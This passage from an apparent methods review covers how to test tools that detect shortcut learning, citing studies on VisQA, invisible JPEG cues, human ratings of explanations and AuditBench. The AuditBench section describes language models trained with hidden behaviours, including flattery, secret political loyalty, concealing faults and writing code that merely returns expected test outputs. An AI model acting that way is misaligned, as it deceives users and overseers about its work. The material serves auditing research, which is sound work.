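Both studies used fixed explanations, whereas an interactive tool lets a person follow up on a suspicion. Jaunet and colleagues tested VisQA with six experts who were experienced in building deep networks and were not involved in the project. In remote sessions of about two hours, each expert learned to use the tool and then examined six image-question pairs. With the model's outputs hidden, the experts had to predict its answer and whether that answer would be correct, and judge whether the model was exploiting a bias or reasoning.

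| Judgement | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer would be correct | about 75% right |
| The exact answer | 61% right |
| Whether the model exploited a bias | 75% "precision" |

Jaunet and colleagues apparently use "precision" to mean the share of all judgements that are right, since they compare the figure with 50% for random guessing. The term normally means the share of positive judgements that are right.

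Six experts each judged the same six cases, and 27 of the 36 judgements were correct. If the judgements were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 86%. But a case that was easy for one expert was probably easy for the others. At the extreme, if the experts had always agreed, the study would contain only six independent judgements, and a person flipping a coin gets at least five out of six right 11% of the time. Jaunet and colleagues call the results encouraging and say they want to repeat the study with more people.

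A larger study would still need a better way to score the experts' judgments. Nobody had planted a bias in the model, so Jaunet and colleagues followed GQA-OOD and scored the experts by how rare the answer was for that kind of question. Rarity is a reasonable way to estimate bias across thousands of questions, but it is weak evidence about a single one, because a model can reason its way to a common answer or reach a rare one through a different shortcut. An expert could also have scored well by ignoring the attention maps and considering only whether the answer was common. Some cases, such as the missed hair dryer described earlier, fit neither "bias" nor "reasoning".

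The choice of cases may also have favoured the tool. Jaunet and colleagues balanced the cases partly by whether they estimated the model was biased, and they had used VisQA to make that estimate. They may have left out cases in which the attention maps confused even the developers, since these would have been hard to classify.

The study had no group working without VisQA. The experts could see the image and the question, which are often enough to guess whether a model will have trouble. Jaunet and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people using a simpler attention display also predicted correctness about 75% of the time, and another in which people predicted the exact answer 51% of the time. They add that the comparison isn't direct because the participants were different.

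The interviews are more useful for improving the tool than for validating it. All six experts found the attention map and its interactions most useful, and four named the statistics for each head as the least useful. The experts also wanted to jump from one case to similar ones, to see whether a behaviour recurred.

### Traces that no viewer can see

A person can discover a tag by looking carefully, but some shortcuts aren't visible in the image. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. For example, saving a photograph as a JPEG discards an amount of detail that depends on the quality setting. These traces can correlate with what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

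To test whether networks exploit this, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the images in ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied the probability that an image got its class's settings instead of random ones. As this probability rose, the trained networks became better at identifying the JPEG settings and relied on them more to classify images. At high probabilities, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed like the training images. This is the usual pattern of a shortcut, although the photographs in both tests would have looked the same to a person.

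They also measured the dependence on JPEG settings directly, using a simple classifier that labels a test image by finding the most similar examples. In one condition, only the examples of the correct class have the same JPEG settings as the test image. In the other, only the examples of the wrong classes do. If accuracy is 80% in the first condition and 70% in the second, the JPEG settings account for a difference of ten percentage points. A network unaffected by compression would have the same accuracy in both.

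As with the colour of the banana, heatmaps would not help much here, because compression also affects the object's own pixels. A t-SNE map can make such a shortcut visible. Stojnić and colleagues mapped the network's internal vectors for images from two classes, with every image saved under two JPEG settings. For the network trained on the original ImageNet, the points separated by class. For the network trained on images whose JPEG settings were always determined by their class, the points separated by JPEG setting and the classes were almost completely mixed. The pattern was obvious only because the researchers had marked each point with its compression setting. A builder who wants to discover this kind of shortcut should therefore keep the camera and processing data for each image and use a tool that can group results by them.

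The correlations in ordinary datasets are weaker than these planted ones, but they appear to matter too. Networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet, where JPEG settings and classes are more strongly correlated, were more sensitive to the settings. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, its sensitivity to the settings fell sharply and its accuracy on a set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

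### Seeing a cue without objecting to it

People may not be bothered by a shortcut cue even when it is visible. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's decision on whether each situation was dangerous. The explanation for each decision was five more photographs, which participants had learned activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was using the background, whereas varied backgrounds meant it was not.

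Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Each saw 128 combinations in which the five photographs either matched the original in a feature or varied.

| Feature | Rating when all five matched | Rating when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

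For the first three features, which are relevant to danger, people sensibly preferred a match. They should have preferred a varied background, but they slightly favored the same one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 had no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and only five preferred a varied one. The instruction video had warned them that explanations too similar to the original raise doubts about whether the AI will cope with other images.

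The experiment may underestimate what builders would notice. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were asked to rate the AI, not to look for defects. The manipulation was also subtle, because in the "varied" condition two or three of the five photographs still had the original background. But builders often meet spurious features in this form, as something that several examples happen to share. Even when a tool displays the shared background, the user still has to conclude that it shouldn't be there.

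### Automated investigators

Some recent work automates the search for shortcuts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that proposes an attribute a vision model might rely on, tests this hypothesis on the model, and revises it if the results contradict it. Such an agent can both find possible shortcuts and check them with the edited-image test.

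Automated investigators are also convenient for comparing tools because they can search for the same planted defect afresh with each tool, which a person who has already found it can't do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used them to compare tools on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most of these behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, aren't shortcuts in the sense used here, but one is close, in which a model that can't solve a programming problem writes code that only returns the expected results for the test cases.

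Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and ran it 16 times for each model and tool. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Additional tool | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
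| Continuations of raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, from many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Replies whose opening words the tool supplies, from many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3 |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had undergone the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

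Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool, as in two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own prompts for text continuation. Sometimes the tool distracted it, as when altering a model's activations produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but failed to interpret it. For the model that cheats on test cases, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

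The same tool worked well for a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it could also see features related to regulation and government. A developer who evaluated the tool on only one of these models could have reached a different conclusion depending on which model they used.

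All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so *AuditBench* can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. Each run allows ten guesses, so a tool that encourages many unfounded guesses is penalised little. The results also cover only one inexpensive investigator, and a person or a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

### How to test a tool

These studies suggest how a team could find out whether its own tool works:

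1. **Plant several kinds of shortcut.** The set should include a local cue such as a tag, a diffuse one such as a blur and an invisible one such as a compression setting. The team should calculate the spurious score to make sure that each network really uses its cue, and include some with intermediate scores, since real networks may use a cue only part of the time.
2. **Include sound networks.** Some of these should have seen the cue equally often in every class. Otherwise a participant could pass the test by flagging every network that has ever been near a tag.
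3. **Assign people at random to work with or without the tool.** Both groups need the same images, the same time and the same freedom to try edited inputs, so that the tool is the only difference. Furby (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, uses a layout of this kind, with an accurate and an inaccurate model, each with and without explanations.
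4. **Keep the participants blind.** They shouldn't know which networks are defective or what the cues are. The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tells participants that the models use spurious concepts, gives snow behind wolves as an example and asks them to mark such concepts for removal. That is a good test of sorting suspects, but not of discovery.
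5. **Ask for the cue, not just a rating.** A participant who distrusts a network because of its odd treatment of ears hasn't found the tag.

A third group that gets a sham explanation is worth adding if there are enough participants. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of 1,150 people in which one group received maps that marked whatever stood out in a picture, regardless of the model. This group was worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who got no explanation. So a real tool that outperforms only the sham may be no better than showing people the images without an explanation.

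The team should report detections and false alarms together. Suppose a study produces these results:

| Group | Defective networks flagged | Sound networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 70% | 50% |
| Without the tool | 40% | 10% |

The first column alone overstates the tool's benefit, because builders also flag more sound networks when they use it. Suppose that ten of every hundred networks a company trains are defective. With the tool, the builders would flag seven of these and 45 sound ones, so 13% of the flagged networks would be defective. Without it, they would flag four defective networks and nine sound ones, so the share would be 31%. The tool might still be worth using if an edited-image test can check each flagged network in a few minutes, but not if each one leads to weeks of retraining.

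A study needs many more than six participants. It needs about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who find a shortcut, at the usual 5% significance level and with one judgement per person. Having each person judge several networks adds less information than getting the same number of judgements from different people, because one person's judgements are related, and anybody who has found a tag in one network will look for tags in the next.

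Participants may also find something that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models already had quirks before the hidden behaviours were added, which makes it harder to decide whether an investigator has succeeded. In an image study, the unplanted cue could be a black bar or a common background colour that the team had overlooked. Before counting such a report as a false alarm, the team should add or remove the reported cue in a set of images and see whether the network's answers change.
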